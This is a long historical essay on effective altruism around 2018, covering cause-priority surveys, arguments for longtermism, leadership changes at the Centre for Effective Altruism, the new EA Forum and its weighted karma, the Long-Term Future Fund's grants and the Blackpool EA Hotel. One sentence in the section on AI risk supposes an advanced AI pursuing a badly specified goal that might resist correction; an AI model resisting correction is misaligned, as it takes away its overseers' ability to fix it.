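# Effective altruism in 2018: the new EA Forum, the EA Hotel and the turn toward the long-term future

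## The effective altruism movement at the start of 2018

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most, and then act on what they find. It emerged around 2010 from moral philosophy, research into which charities work, and online discussion of how to reason well. Its leaders in 2018 still reflected this mixture. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), a survey by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asked 29 people how they first came across EA's ideas. Eight mentioned Peter Singer, the philosopher who argues that the well-off have a duty to help distant strangers in extreme poverty. Six mentioned LessWrong, a website about rationality that had long taken an interest in AI, and five mentioned William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found several EA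 organisations.

Far more people followed the movement than took an active part in it. The EA Newsletter (2018) of 9 January went to 50,395 subscribers, while the EA Forum, the main discussion site, had about 500 active members, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*.

### Causes and organisations

Effective altruists usually choose a problem before a charity. They ask how much harm the problem does, how many people already work on it, and how much an extra pound or hour would achieve. These questions lead most of them to a few cause areas. Global poverty and health has the firmest evidence, because researchers can run trials. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had just recommended a programme that gave very poor rural labourers $20 towards travel, so that they could find city work between planting and harvest. Animal welfare work mostly focuses on farm animals. Work on existential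 risk tries to prevent human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Movement building, or "meta" work, covers local groups, careers advice and research into priorities, on the theory that one more committed person can do more good than one more donation.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that would soon change its leaders, was the central organisation. It ran the movement's conferences, forum, funds and support for local groups. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, was legally part of CEA. Another CEA project, EA Funds, let donors give to one of four pooled funds, for global development, animal welfare, the long-term future or the EA community. Each fund's managers chose the recipients.

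Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a separate organization and the movement's largest funder. It funded other causes as well as the long-term future. The November 2018 EA Newsletter listed its latest grants: $4 million for a California ballot measure on farm animals, about $2.6 million for genetics research at Duke University, about $1 million for malaria research and $200,000 for drought-tolerant rice in India.

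The same few people were involved in several of these organisations. Nick Beckstead was a CEA trustee when 80,000 Hours' *How important are future generations?* (2013) summarised his research. By 2018 he worked at Open Philanthropy and managed two of the four EA Funds. One leader who answered the 2018 survey wanted a long-term fund run by someone "with more bandwidth than Nick Beckstead".

### The argument for longtermism

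Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is the first priority. Beckstead had already argued by 2013 that a cause's effect on the long-term direction of civilisation is likely to be the most important thing about it. The argument assumes that future people matter, that there may be very many of them, and that people alive now can affect their prospects. The standard academic statement of the view, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), came later, and the Forethought Foundation would fund further academic research on the question.

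Few readers will dispute that future people matter. Buried waste that poisons a village in two hundred years does as much harm as waste that poisons it tomorrow. Some economists nevertheless discount future welfare simply because it lies in the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today outweighs about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Longtermists reply that the good reasons to discount money, such as economic growth, don't make a later life worth less.

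A harder objection comes from the "person-affecting" view that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. A person who is never born loses nothing, so on this view human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. Longtermists can answer that many people will exist whatever we do, and that we can still make their lives better or worse. This answer is limited because large decisions also change who meets whom and which children they have, so on the strictest version of the view, our choices could make hardly anyone in the distant future worse off. The argument for preventing extinction therefore depends on a contested position in population ethics, unless the danger is near enough that protecting people now alive is reason enough to act.

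The second premise rests on very large numbers. Greaves and MacAskill compare the 5,000 years of recorded history with the 200,000 or more years still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, and with the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable. Longtermists multiply such figures by their probability, so a 1% chance of surviving the full billion years adds ten million years to the expected future, or half a million twenty-year generations.

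But civilisation may not last. If the risk of extinction stays constant at *r* per year, the expected future is only about 1/*r* years, so an annual risk of one in a thousand gives an expected thousand years. The usual reply is that humanity might pass through a dangerous period and then become much safer, and even a small chance of that accounts for most of the expected length of the future. The arithmetic is correct, but it means that nearly all the expected value comes from an unlikely and very long future.

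Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can influence such a future. The effects of most actions fade or spread unpredictably, and a donor who hopes to help people in the year 3000 will never find out whether it worked. An early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, calls this "the intractability objection" and answers it with the idea of attractor states, conditions that the world tends to stay in once it has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example because it is irreversible, and a permanently entrenched political order would be another. Someone who shifts the odds between such states affects everything that comes after, without having to forecast the details. A donor who doubts that any current project does this can fund research into what would.

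That answer shows how an action could have lasting effects, but not whether a given grant makes extinction less likely, or by how much. If the estimated reduction is tiny, the case for the grant depends on being willing to spend large sums on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, which many careful people refuse to do. Longtermism by itself also does not settle what to do, as 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* acknowledges.

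### Why AI came first, and how few people worked on it

Many who accepted the argument concluded that advanced AI was the most important risk to work on, followed by engineered pandemics. They reached this view partly by elimination. Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so the yearly danger from them must be low. Nuclear war and climate change could kill vast numbers of people but would probably leave survivors, and many specialists already worked on both.

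An AI system more capable than people at most tasks, and pursuing a goal its designers had specified badly, might resist correction and leave them no second attempt. The same technology could help with every other problem if the transition went well, and a bad transition could settle who or what controlled the future even if it killed no one. People who cared mainly about reducing suffering could also have reason to prioritise AI. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor of the Foundational Research Institute had recently argued that superintelligence might cause, or prevent, suffering on an astronomical scale. The weak point of the case for working on AI in 2018 was its lack of evidence. No existing system came close to such power, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that research done so early would apply to the systems eventually built.

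Two small fields had formed around the problem. AI safety is technical research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers in the field worked on contemporary machine learning, assuming that more powerful systems would grow out of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley preferred to work out the mathematics of reasoning agents first. MIRI was the largest organisation devoted solely to existential risk from AI, and its planned budget for 2019 was about $4.8 million, not much more than Open Philanthropy's single grant for the California ballot measure. University groups in Berkeley and Oxford and safety teams at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind also worked on AI safety. The field was small enough for one volunteer to review a year's output, organisation by organisation, in a single post on the EA Forum. The Alignment Forum, a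 site for technical discussion among safety researchers, and DeepMind's safety blog started only in the autumn of 2018.

AI governance, meaning research and policy work on how states, companies and institutions should manage advanced AI, was even newer. In January 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a week-long retreat on AI strategy with 45 participants, which gives a rough idea of the field's size.

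The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours said their own organisations were shorter of talent than of funding, rating the shortages 2.8 and 1.5 out of 4. When asked what the movement as a whole would need over the next five years, they most often chose government and policy experts (23 votes), followed by operations staff (21) and experts in machine learning or AI (19). Eighteen of them also estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer was $2.5 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million. 80,000 Hours warned that the median is hard to interpret because respondents had different ideas of what else the money would do.

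### What members and leaders preferred

The EA Survey, an annual online questionnaire, ran from 23 April to 25 May 2018 and reached 3,537 people. About a third of them came through the movement's own newsletter, and Whetstone and Hurford (2018) cautioned in *EA Survey 2018 Series* against treating the results as representative of all effective altruists. Of the 2,601 respondents who called themselves effective altruists, 2,455 rated at least one cause. For each cause, they could answer that it should be the top priority or near the top, that it deserved significant resources, some resources or none, or that they were not sure.

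Global poverty was clearly the most popular cause. Rethink Priorities found that 65% of respondents rated it a top or near-top priority, while most other causes scored between 31% and 48%. Reducing risks from AI was the second most common top priority, at 19.3% of respondents. The survey split the long-term future into several options (AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks), which put it at a disadvantage. When the analysts combined these options, the gap narrowed but poverty stayed ahead.

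80,000 Hours surveyed a different group, the movement's leaders. It received 37 responses, most of them in June 2018 at a leaders' meeting in Oakland, California; another 18 people did not reply. It asked how large a donation to each of the other three EA Funds would do as much good as $1,000 given to the EA Community Fund. An answer of $20,000 for the global development fund rated that fund at 5 on a scale where the EA Community Fund is 100. To check for bias in its sample, 80,000 Hours then asked people who had identified as effective altruists before they took jobs at GiveWell or at recommended poverty and animal charities, and 13 of them replied.

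| Fund | Leaders, median (27 people) | Poverty and animal welfare staff, median (11 to 13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 167 | 100 |
| EA Community | 100 | 100 |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 133 |
| Global Development | 5 | 33 |

Eighteen leaders ranked the Long-Term Future Fund first, and one ranked the global development fund first. Individual answers varied widely. The Long-Term Future Fund scored 16 at the 10th percentile and 283 at the 90th.

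Some of the gap between leaders' and members' answers comes from how the questions were worded. Members said how much priority a whole cause should have, while leaders compared small donations to particular funds. A person can believe that poverty deserves most of the world's charitable money and still think that the next $1,000 achieves more in a field of a few dozen researchers. Answers also depended on the format of the question. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* again reported global poverty as the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to pick just one broad area, the long-term future came first with 40.8%.

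Leaders and ordinary members probably did differ in their priorities, although the sample of leaders was skewed, with ten working on the long-term future and two on poverty. The result held when 80,000 Hours gave each organisation one vote, and it weakened but did not reverse when the poverty and animal welfare staff were included. Among ordinary members, those on the EA Forum also favoured AI more and poverty less than those who were not, so the leaders seem to show a stronger form of a tendency already present among more involved members. That tendency is loose, since none of Rethink Priorities' models explained more than 17% of the variation in preferences.

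Leaders had spent longer with the arguments for longtermism, and argument does seem to have changed people's minds. In 2019, 42% of respondents said they had changed cause since joining, most of them away from global poverty. 80,000 Hours also listed less flattering explanations for the leaders' views, including intellectual fashion, a taste for counterintuitive conclusions, and a habit of hiring people who already agree. People who disagreed may also have left, in which case they would not appear in a survey of current members. The leaders' near-consensus is therefore weak evidence for longtermism, but it mattered a great deal in practice because they made the grants, did the hiring and gave the careers advice. Members have since moved some way towards the leaders' view. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that in the 2024 survey, the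 latest available, about 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, level with global health and poverty.

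## New leadership at the Centre for Effective Altruism and a new EA Forum

CEA had three leaders within nine months. In May 2018, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe replaced Tara Mac Aulay, who had joined in 2015 to manage operations and later ran the charity. Hesketh-Rowe left in January 2019, and Max Dalton took over. During those months CEA published a new introduction to effective altruism, which some members thought misrepresented them, and moved the EA Forum to new software.

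### Three leaders

Hesketh-Rowe was marketing and communications manager until August 2017, then head of community, and became chief operating officer in February 2018. On 3 May 2018, CEA announced her promotion to chief executive and said she had already been doing the job for several months while Mac Aulay cut her own hours.

Mac Aulay was leaving for a "new EA project", which CEA did not name but described as urgent, potentially very valuable and highly speculative. The project is more likely to have been Lantern Ventures than Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm that she and Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2017, although neither outlet cited here connects Lantern with CEA's announcement. The dates don't fit Alameda, because she left it on 9 April 2018 with the rest of its management team and half its staff, according to DL News' *‘Manipulative’ SBF led Alameda’s co-founder to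 quit in 2018*. Her work there may explain her shorter hours at CEA before then. She went on to start Lantern, another trading firm, with several former Alameda employees. It had run for seven years by 2025, according to CoinDesk's *Ex-Alameda Co-Founder's Crypto Trading Firm Lantern Ventures Said to Be Winding Down*, so it began in about 2018.

Mac Aulay later said that she resigned from Alameda partly over "risk management and business ethics". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that CEA's trustees considered allegations about Bankman-Fried's business practices in 2018 and took no action. The account relies on one unnamed person, who also said that Bankman-Fried stayed on the board of CEA's American arm until 2019. The collapse of his exchange, FTX, in 2022 badly damaged the movement's reputation.

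Hesketh-Rowe's departure became public on 8 February 2019. CEA said she had agreed to step down, and that she, the trustees, the US board and management all thought this best for the organisation. It gave no specific reason. It praised her record as COO and described the chief executive's role as "incredibly challenging".

The search for a permanent successor took nine months. A committee of five asked more than 70 people for names and looked closely at about a dozen candidates before the trustees chose Dalton, the interim director, in October 2019. The committee included Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about two-thirds of CEA's funding. In its announcement, CEA credited Dalton with meeting outside commitments more consistently and admitted that it had often fallen short on past projects. It softened the wording a month later because some readers had inferred that the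 committee had more serious concerns than it meant to convey.

### The most committed first

CEA planned its work around a "funnel", a model of how people become more involved in the movement. A large audience enters at the top, some become participants and then contributors, and a small core remains at the bottom. In 2018 CEA concentrated on people at the bottom, who already understood the ideas, gave a lot of time or money, and might move into full-time work with some help. It planned to extend this work in 2019 to people further up the funnel, such as those who had joined a local group or tried out a giving pledge.

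CEA's plan to serve the more involved members first made sense for a movement whose leaders complained of a shortage of talent. But those members leaned towards AI and the long-term future, so the plan also favoured those causes, whether or not CEA intended it to.

CEA's core budget was $4 million for 2018 and $5 million for 2019. It budgeted a further $3.7 million for EA Grants, which funded individuals and projects, and Community Building Grants, which paid organisers of local groups. A supporter who read the fundraising appeal hoped that 2019 would be a year of "doing the basics well", and suggested that CEA answer emails within 48 hours and keep 80% of its public commitments on time. CEA replied that planning and communication were already priorities. But it had promised a review of its 2018 work for early 2019, and on 30 April it said that the change of leader had delayed the review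 and that it might never publish one. Three weeks later it also postponed an impact review of the two grant programmes. Donors therefore had little evidence of whether the money spent on the most committed members had been used well.

### The Handbook dispute

In early May 2018 CEA released the second edition of its EA Handbook, a free collection of essays and conference talks for people who had already shown some interest in the movement. Dalton compiled it with Stefan Schubert to replace a three-year-old edition. CEA wrote in *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (2018) that it hoped the handbook would become a reference point for newcomers and that local groups would share it with their members.

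One reader counted the pages and found that AI filled 45.7% of the part on causes. The articles on animal welfare and global poverty each devoted more than half their length to reasons someone might not choose that cause, and much of that space dealt with the far future. The reader argued that a newcomer would think the movement agreed on AI, when only 16% of respondents to the EA Survey had made it their top cause. The reader accepted that CEA was entitled to strong opinions, but wanted a title such as "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism".

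Another commenter replied that, among the staff of organisations that posted updates in the EA Newsletter, about 66% worked for groups focused on the far future, 22% on global poverty and 12% on animals. By that measure 45% for AI was not far off, though the commenter doubted that the Handbook should reflect what full-time effective altruists worked on. Other replies under *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook* criticised the method. A person who chose global poverty on EA grounds might well work for Oxfam or a government aid department, which had no reason to send updates to the newsletter. The count also left out the Good Food Institute, an animal welfare group founded on EA principles. Each side had picked a population that suited its conclusion, and Dalton made much the same point when he said that the "electorate" of EA was ill-defined.

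Dalton apologised for not consulting more widely. He said he had included three articles on AI because the subject was unusual and easy to misunderstand. The collection had grown out of a series of web pages, so it contained only material produced by CEA or speakers at its events, and he called his failure to reconsider this a mistake. CEA revised the contents on 23 May and made clearer that the selection was its own. Dalton also planned to add pieces on how to compare problems, on farm animals and on the disputed evidence for deworming. CEA then gave the next edition a lower priority, citing the leadership change and the launch of the new Forum. A third edition eventually appeared, and at least one critic thought it repeated the mistakes of the second.

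The reader who had counted the pages also noticed that people were criticising the Handbook's content on Facebook, while commenters on the EA Forum mostly pointed out typos and formatting errors. The reader had at first kept quiet on the Forum too, so as not to "rock the boat".

### Why the Forum needed new software

CEA wanted most of the movement's thinking to happen on the Forum, where people could find it and argue with it, instead of on scattered blogs and in unpublished notes. Ryan Carey, who set up the site, had asked CEA to take it over in 2017. CEA's developers did not know the code well enough to improve it, and Trike Apps, the company that hosted and maintained the site, was going to stop at the end of 2018.

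CEA weighed four options in the first half of the year. It could adapt an off-the-shelf discussion platform, but found none that suited its purpose as well as LessWrong's new software. It could learn the old code and move it to another server, but Trike Apps warned that the setup was brittle and would be hard to get running elsewhere. Building a site from scratch would have repeated much of the work LessWrong's developers had just done. That left copying LessWrong's code and customising it.

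LessWrong had faced the same problem with a very similar old site, so its team already knew how to move posts, accounts and links across. Its code had run in public for nearly a year. Its developers worked in Berkeley, near CEA's own developers, and agreed to provide support. The main risk was that the software was new and had neither a large company nor many volunteer programmers supporting it. CEA planned to change as little as possible, so that people who understood the code would still do most of the maintenance. It kept to that plan. The lead developer, commenting on *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched*, called the new site a copy "with fairly minimal changes", and one early user complained that the two sites were almost indistinguishable.

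CEA had hoped to switch to the new Forum in late August or early September. After months of testing, it launched on 7 November, about two months late but well before the hosting ran out. Some planned features, including the Community section and linked series of posts, were not yet ready.

### What changed for readers and writers

The old Forum listed posts by date, newest first, so every new post pushed older ones down the page. The new Forum ranked posts by votes and engagement, using a modified version of the formula from Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers. This meant good posts could stay near the top for longer, while weak ones would sink without displacing others. CEA hoped the change would encourage people to post rough drafts and links, which the old layout had discouraged.

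Posts about the movement, such as updates from organisations, went into a separate Community section. Aaron Gertler, a writer CEA had just hired, explained in *What's Changing With the New Forum?* (2018) that this let new users learn about the ideas before encountering the community's internal business. A post that fitted both sections went to Community by default. The split kept the front page readable, but it also made criticism of EA organisations less prominent than essays on topics such as malaria.

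Until then, the moderators had mostly removed spam. CEA considered paying them to give detailed feedback on posts and comments. By the launch it had scaled back this plan, and Gertler expected moderators mainly to encourage good contributors and very rarely to delete anything. Some users had said they found the Forum intimidating because a post could attract a lot of criticism and few suggestions. The new guidelines asked critics to help improve an idea as well as find fault with it, and allowed people to write under pseudonyms.

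CEA also announced monthly prizes of $999, $500 and $200 for the best posts, initially for a three-month trial. The first prize was $999 because a round $1,000 would have complicated the accounts. The judges were the four moderators, including Dalton, and the three users with the highest scores on the site. CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for November 2018* gives the third prize as $250, rather than the advertised $200. First place went to an account of one organisation's hiring round and second to a critical review of the climate charity Cool Earth. CEA announced that a review of the year's AI safety research won in December, ahead of posts on mental health and on a start-up making alternatives to meat. The judges did not favour one cause in this small sample. The prizes continued after the trial, and the round that Gertler reported in *EA Forum Prize* (2021) had five prizes for posts, the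 largest $500.

### Who gets how many votes

The most disputed change concerned karma, a user's running score from other people's votes. On the new site karma also set how much a user's own votes counted. A click gave a normal vote, and holding the button down gave a strong one. CEA announced these weights, among others:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
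| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 16 |

A newcomer's vote therefore counted as 1, even if they held the button down to cast a strong vote. A user with 1,000 karma had a normal vote worth 2 and a strong vote worth 6. A strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma would have been worth 9, but nobody on the Forum had reached that level in 2018, so the strongest vote anyone could cast was 8.

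Before launch, CEA listed accusations of elitism among the plan's risks. It replied that people who had contributed a lot should have more say over what was good than new users, and that the users with the most karma held very different views. Voting power also rises slowly with karma, so a user with 5,000 karma would need 500,000 to double a strong vote from 8 to 16.

The slow rise is a good answer to the fear that two or three people might come to control the site, but it is less reassuring about established members as a group, because voting power rises fastest at the start. The first 1,000 points of karma multiply the weight of a strong vote by six, and the next 9,000 increase it by only half. Karma also compounds, since a vote from a high-karma user gives the recipient more karma than a newcomer's vote would. Authors could also strongly upvote their own posts, a feature CEA intended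 for contributions they thought unusually valuable. An author with 5,000 karma could start a post at 8 points, while a newcomer's started at 1. CEA said it would watch for people who strongly upvoted everything they wrote.

Weighted votes hardly affect a post with a hundred voters, but they can determine the score of a comment with four. *Revisiting the karma system*, a later critique on the Forum, makes this point and adds that high-karma users tend to be the people already most committed to EA. Its author had written fewer than a dozen full posts and could already cast a strong vote worth 5. CEA's point about varied viewpoints only partly answers the objection, because experienced members can disagree about causes and still share assumptions that an outsider would question. Forum members also already favoured AI more than other effective altruists did.

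Forum users have continued to argue about weighted votes. One commenter under *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* thought it obvious that the system encouraged groupthink, while another defended it as a way to keep up standards when many new people arrive. The thread also records that normal votes no longer rise to 3, a small retreat from the original plan. In April 2025, Toby Tremlett, who works on the Forum for CEA, defended the system in response to *Poll*, a post about whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. He usually agreed with the crowd about posts voted below zero, and thought weighted votes helped to keep moderation manageable. He granted that the system could go wrong if high-karma users came to represent an old orthodoxy, but saw no sign of this. His is an experienced insider's impression, and any newcomers who gave up after a few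 downvotes would not be on the Forum to dispute it.

### The worry about copying LessWrong

A commenter on CEA's plan argued that votes change what people write as well as what they read, much as likes do on Facebook, and that LessWrong's system might be distorting discussion in ways its designers did not understand. If the Forum used the same system, both sites would have the same faults.

Suppose that two sites each use a voting system that discourages 10% of good comments. If the systems have unrelated faults, only about 1% of good comments will be discouraged on both sites, and writers can post the rest on one or the other. If the systems are identical, the full 10% will be discouraged on both. The commenter suggested that the Forum score posts by their average vote instead of the total, or hide the scores. Another user objected that every voting system distorts something, and that the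 old Forum already shared its method with Reddit. That is true, but the argument for variety holds even if the systems are equally flawed.

CEA's developers had thought that sharing code would reduce risk by making the site easier to maintain, but they conceded that it also tied the two sites' faults together. They wanted to finish the move before changing anything, and said that the Forum could have a different karma system later. This was reasonable, since the old hosting was about to end. But the Forum kept LessWrong's basic design, in which weighted votes add up to a visible total, so the commenter's experiment never took place.

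### CEA and the Forum in 2026

Zachary Robinson, a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, has led CEA since February 2024. When CEA announced the choice in December 2023, it said Dalton had sat on the committee that recommended him. The organisation grew from 18 full-time employees at the end of 2019, by its own count, to 66 core staff at the end of 2025, when its operations cost $21.8 million a year. CEA still plans with a funnel, but now sets growth targets for every stage. Its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports growth of 20–25% at each stage in 2025, after two years of decline following the FTX scandal.

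The Forum has had a smaller share of these resources. *Moving on from the EA Forum* (Sarah, 2026) describes how CEA cut the Forum's staff from about five full-time equivalents to two during 2025, and to roughly one and a half in 2026. Sarah ran the site for about two years before leaving for 80,000 Hours, and Tremlett now runs everything except the engineering. She found that drama attracted the most engagement and produced the worst comments, which was a problem because CEA had designed the site to rank posts partly by engagement. Technical changes, such as adjusting how quickly the front page changed for different visitors, did little to stop the decline in use after FTX. She had also stopped trusting the community to correct itself, and would rather have a smaller, healthier Forum than a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet.

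The partnership over software lasted until LessWrong rebuilt its own site in 2025. That left the Forum with ageing code that was slow to change and expensive to host, and with less than one full-time engineer to maintain it. In June 2026, Etherington announced in *EA Forum Update* (2026) that CEA had begun to replace it with its own code. The first pages to move, mainly the home page and the page that displays posts, account for just over 80% of traffic, and Etherington expected the rest to take another 12 to 18 months.

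## Paying for small projects: the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Hotel

Anyone could post a project idea on the Forum, but in 2018 finding someone to pay for it was hard. The main grantmakers had money but lacked the time to check proposals from one or two people with no track record, and they worried that a bad project could do damage. CEA responded by putting more people in charge of its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Greg Colbourn, who had made money trading cryptocurrency, bought a hotel in Blackpool, where he could house people so cheaply that he did not need to choose them very carefully.

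### One small grant in more than a year

EA Funds opened to donors in February 2017. More than a year later, the LTFF had made one grant, of about $14,000, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on existential risk. The EA Community Fund had also made one, of about $83,000, to EA Sweden. Nick Beckstead managed both funds while working at Open Philanthropy.

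In April 2018 he explained that he was a few months behind an unpublished schedule and planned to spend everything by 1 July. He would not review unsolicited proposals for small new projects, because he had no time to vet them. He worried less about wasting money than about weak projects, which could represent important ideas badly or continue despite failing and keep better ones from replacing them. He told applicants with small new projects to try EA Grants, CEA's own scheme. He expected to make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations he already knew.

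On 22 July Evan Gaensbauer, a Forum user, complained that the LTFF still held more than $1 million and the Community Fund almost $600,000. The LTFF's web page described its manager, Beckstead, as having a record of backing newer organisations, but he meant to back established ones. EA Grants was closed to applications, with no date announced for reopening. CEA staff had promised updates that never came. The managers of the other two funds had paid out $1.5 million and $750,000 that spring. Gaensbauer urged people to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds until CEA improved their management.

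The delay made donations less valuable even if the money eventually went to good projects. Another user, Henry Stanley, had pointed out that the funds held their money in cash, and that EA organisations valued a donation 12% less if it arrived a year late. At that rate, leaving $1 million unspent for a year loses $120,000 in value, more than eight times what the LTFF had given away.

Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would empty both funds, which had become more urgent after an influx of cryptocurrency donations. He had concentrated on his work at Open Philanthropy because it had more money and he could make most of the grants he wanted through it. He did not plan to change his approach, but agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better if CEA could find a suitable one. If Open Philanthropy would fund the best grants anyway, as his reply perhaps unintentionally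 suggested, small donors could add much only through a manager who looked for grants where Open Philanthropy did not.

### The mid-2018 payout

The money went out on 15 August. According to Beckstead's report on the grants, *July 2018* (2018), the LTFF gave about $917,000 to four organisations. MIRI received $488,994; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, received $174,021; CEA received $162,537; and 80,000 Hours received $91,450. The Community Fund paid out about $526,000. Of this, $393,939 went to Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity, and the rest went to CEA and 80,000 Hours.

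Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's staff. He suggested that recipients use the money to save employees' time, for example by paying for childcare or better electronics, since their work was otherwise "much less funding constrained than it used to be". MIRI (2018), one of the recipients, announced its grant together with a $1.02 million donation from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor.

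Paying for childcare for a researcher with scarce skills was an odd use of a fund that had attracted donors by promising to find new organisations, though it may have been money well spent. About $254,000 of the LTFF's money also went to CEA, which ran the fund, and to 80,000 Hours, which was legally part of CEA. Beckstead's reasons for choosing these organisations were in Open Philanthropy's write-ups of its earlier grants to them, so donors learned little about what the fund added.

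### A committee takes over

CEA announced new managers for the LTFF in October 2018. Matt Fallshaw, whose company Trike Apps had hosted the old Forum, became chair, and Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu joined him. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. The fund would now make grants each November, February and June, and publish its reasons. When a commenter said members had foreseen the old problems long before, CEA agreed that their feedback had largely inspired the changes.

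CEA expected that five people could spend more hours on each grant than one person could, and would hear of more projects through their contacts. It thought the largest risk was that the committees would fail to agree. The LTFF's managers were therefore considering approval voting, in which each person votes for every proposal they find acceptable and those with the most votes win. CEA kept a single manager for the global development fund as "something of a control group", but that fund supported such different work that the comparison could not have revealed much.

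One critic on the Forum asked what qualified the new managers to judge research. The critic argued that nobody would fund a vaccine project just because its aim was attractive and its team keen, and that a funder would ask specialists whether the methods could work and whether another laboratory was already doing the same thing. Fallshaw answered that he had followed the field for more than ten years, had sat on MIRI's board and spent nearly half his time on MIRI projects. He said he had picked the others for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, and that they would consult outside experts when they did not know enough. The critic replied that the managers did not all have to be experts, but that they should send each proposal to people who were, as journal editors do.

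By April 2019 the fund had begun publishing its reasons for grants, and those it gave that month partly support the critic. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent AI safety researchers and gave nearly the same explanation each time, that their directions were promising and that he learned a lot from talking with them. He had founded a company with one of the three. Habryka took more outside advice about Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. He doubted that this approach would solve the central problems, but recommended $30,000 because researchers whose judgment he trusted were enthusiastic.

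### Smaller grants to less familiar people

The committee had little to spend at first, since Beckstead had emptied the fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) lists grants totaling $95,500 to five recipients, including $21,000 for a summer school on AI safety and $20,000 for an online forecasting community. More than 50 small projects had applied, and the managers would have liked to give such projects about $250,000. The second round was much larger because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after the first month of applications, and the managers reopened applications for another two weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 recipients, including Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

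| LTFF payout | Total | Established organisations | Individuals and small projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 (Beckstead) | $917,002 | $917,002 | $0 |
| November 2018 (committee) | $95,500 | $50,000 | $45,500 |
| April 2019 (committee) | $875,150 | $250,000 | $625,150 |

The mid-2018 and April 2019 payouts were about the same size, but individuals and small projects got nothing in the first and 71% of the second. MIRI received money in all three rounds, though its share fell from more than half to 6%.

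The applications also raised doubts about the common view that the movement needed people more than money. A commenter on *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) argued that this was true of established organisations, which can only hire so fast, but that small, unproven projects were short of funds. The leaders who had told 80,000 Hours that talent was the greater shortage mostly ran established organisations.

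Gaensbauer reviewed the April grants and called them an enormous improvement. He commented on the original recommendations, which the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) had posted on the Forum, and judged that neither individual donors nor large funders would have found 20 of the 23 projects, worth 73% of the money. That was probably a little generous, because private donors, not CEA, paid for two of the 20: a project to prevent burnout and a plan to give Harry Potter fan fiction to winners of mathematics olympiads.

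### Why the fund closed in 2026

By July 2021 the fund had a new chair, Asya Bergal, and had replaced its fixed rounds with applications at any time (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). It still relied on part-time assessors who spent most of the week on other work. The idea was that someone who ran a project or did research would judge similar work better than a full-time official.

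In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund by then, wrote in the announcement that other funders now made many small grants in AI safety, and that he and his colleagues thought they could do more good elsewhere. He also wrote that some of the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for CEA, so he had begun to limit which grants he considered. He did not want to pass on the fund's name, because its record reflected the judgement of particular people.

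The LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds, an average of a little over $40,000 each. The LTFF's managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, most of it to be spent through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding scheme that Habryka had started. The rest, about $1 million, went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin runs the new fund full-time, and EA Funds is hiring a second full-time grantmaker. Its grants will typically be below $150,000. It will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI, which is narrower than the LTFF's official scope, though in practice the LTFF had come to deal mostly with AI.

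### A hotel for £130,000

Colbourn took possession of his hotel in May 2018 and published a detailed plan the next month. Effective altruists could live there free for up to two years while they studied, did research or started a project. A manager would handle the cooking, cleaning and laundry.

The plan depended on Blackpool's low property prices. Colbourn had paid £130,000 for 17 bedrooms. A 7% return on that sum would require rent of £9,100 a year, or £535 per room. Food at £2.75 a day came to about £1,000 a year per resident, and pocket money of £30 a week came to £1,560. Staff took about a third of the budget. With staff and bills included, he estimated a total of £5,700 a year per resident if each had their own room.

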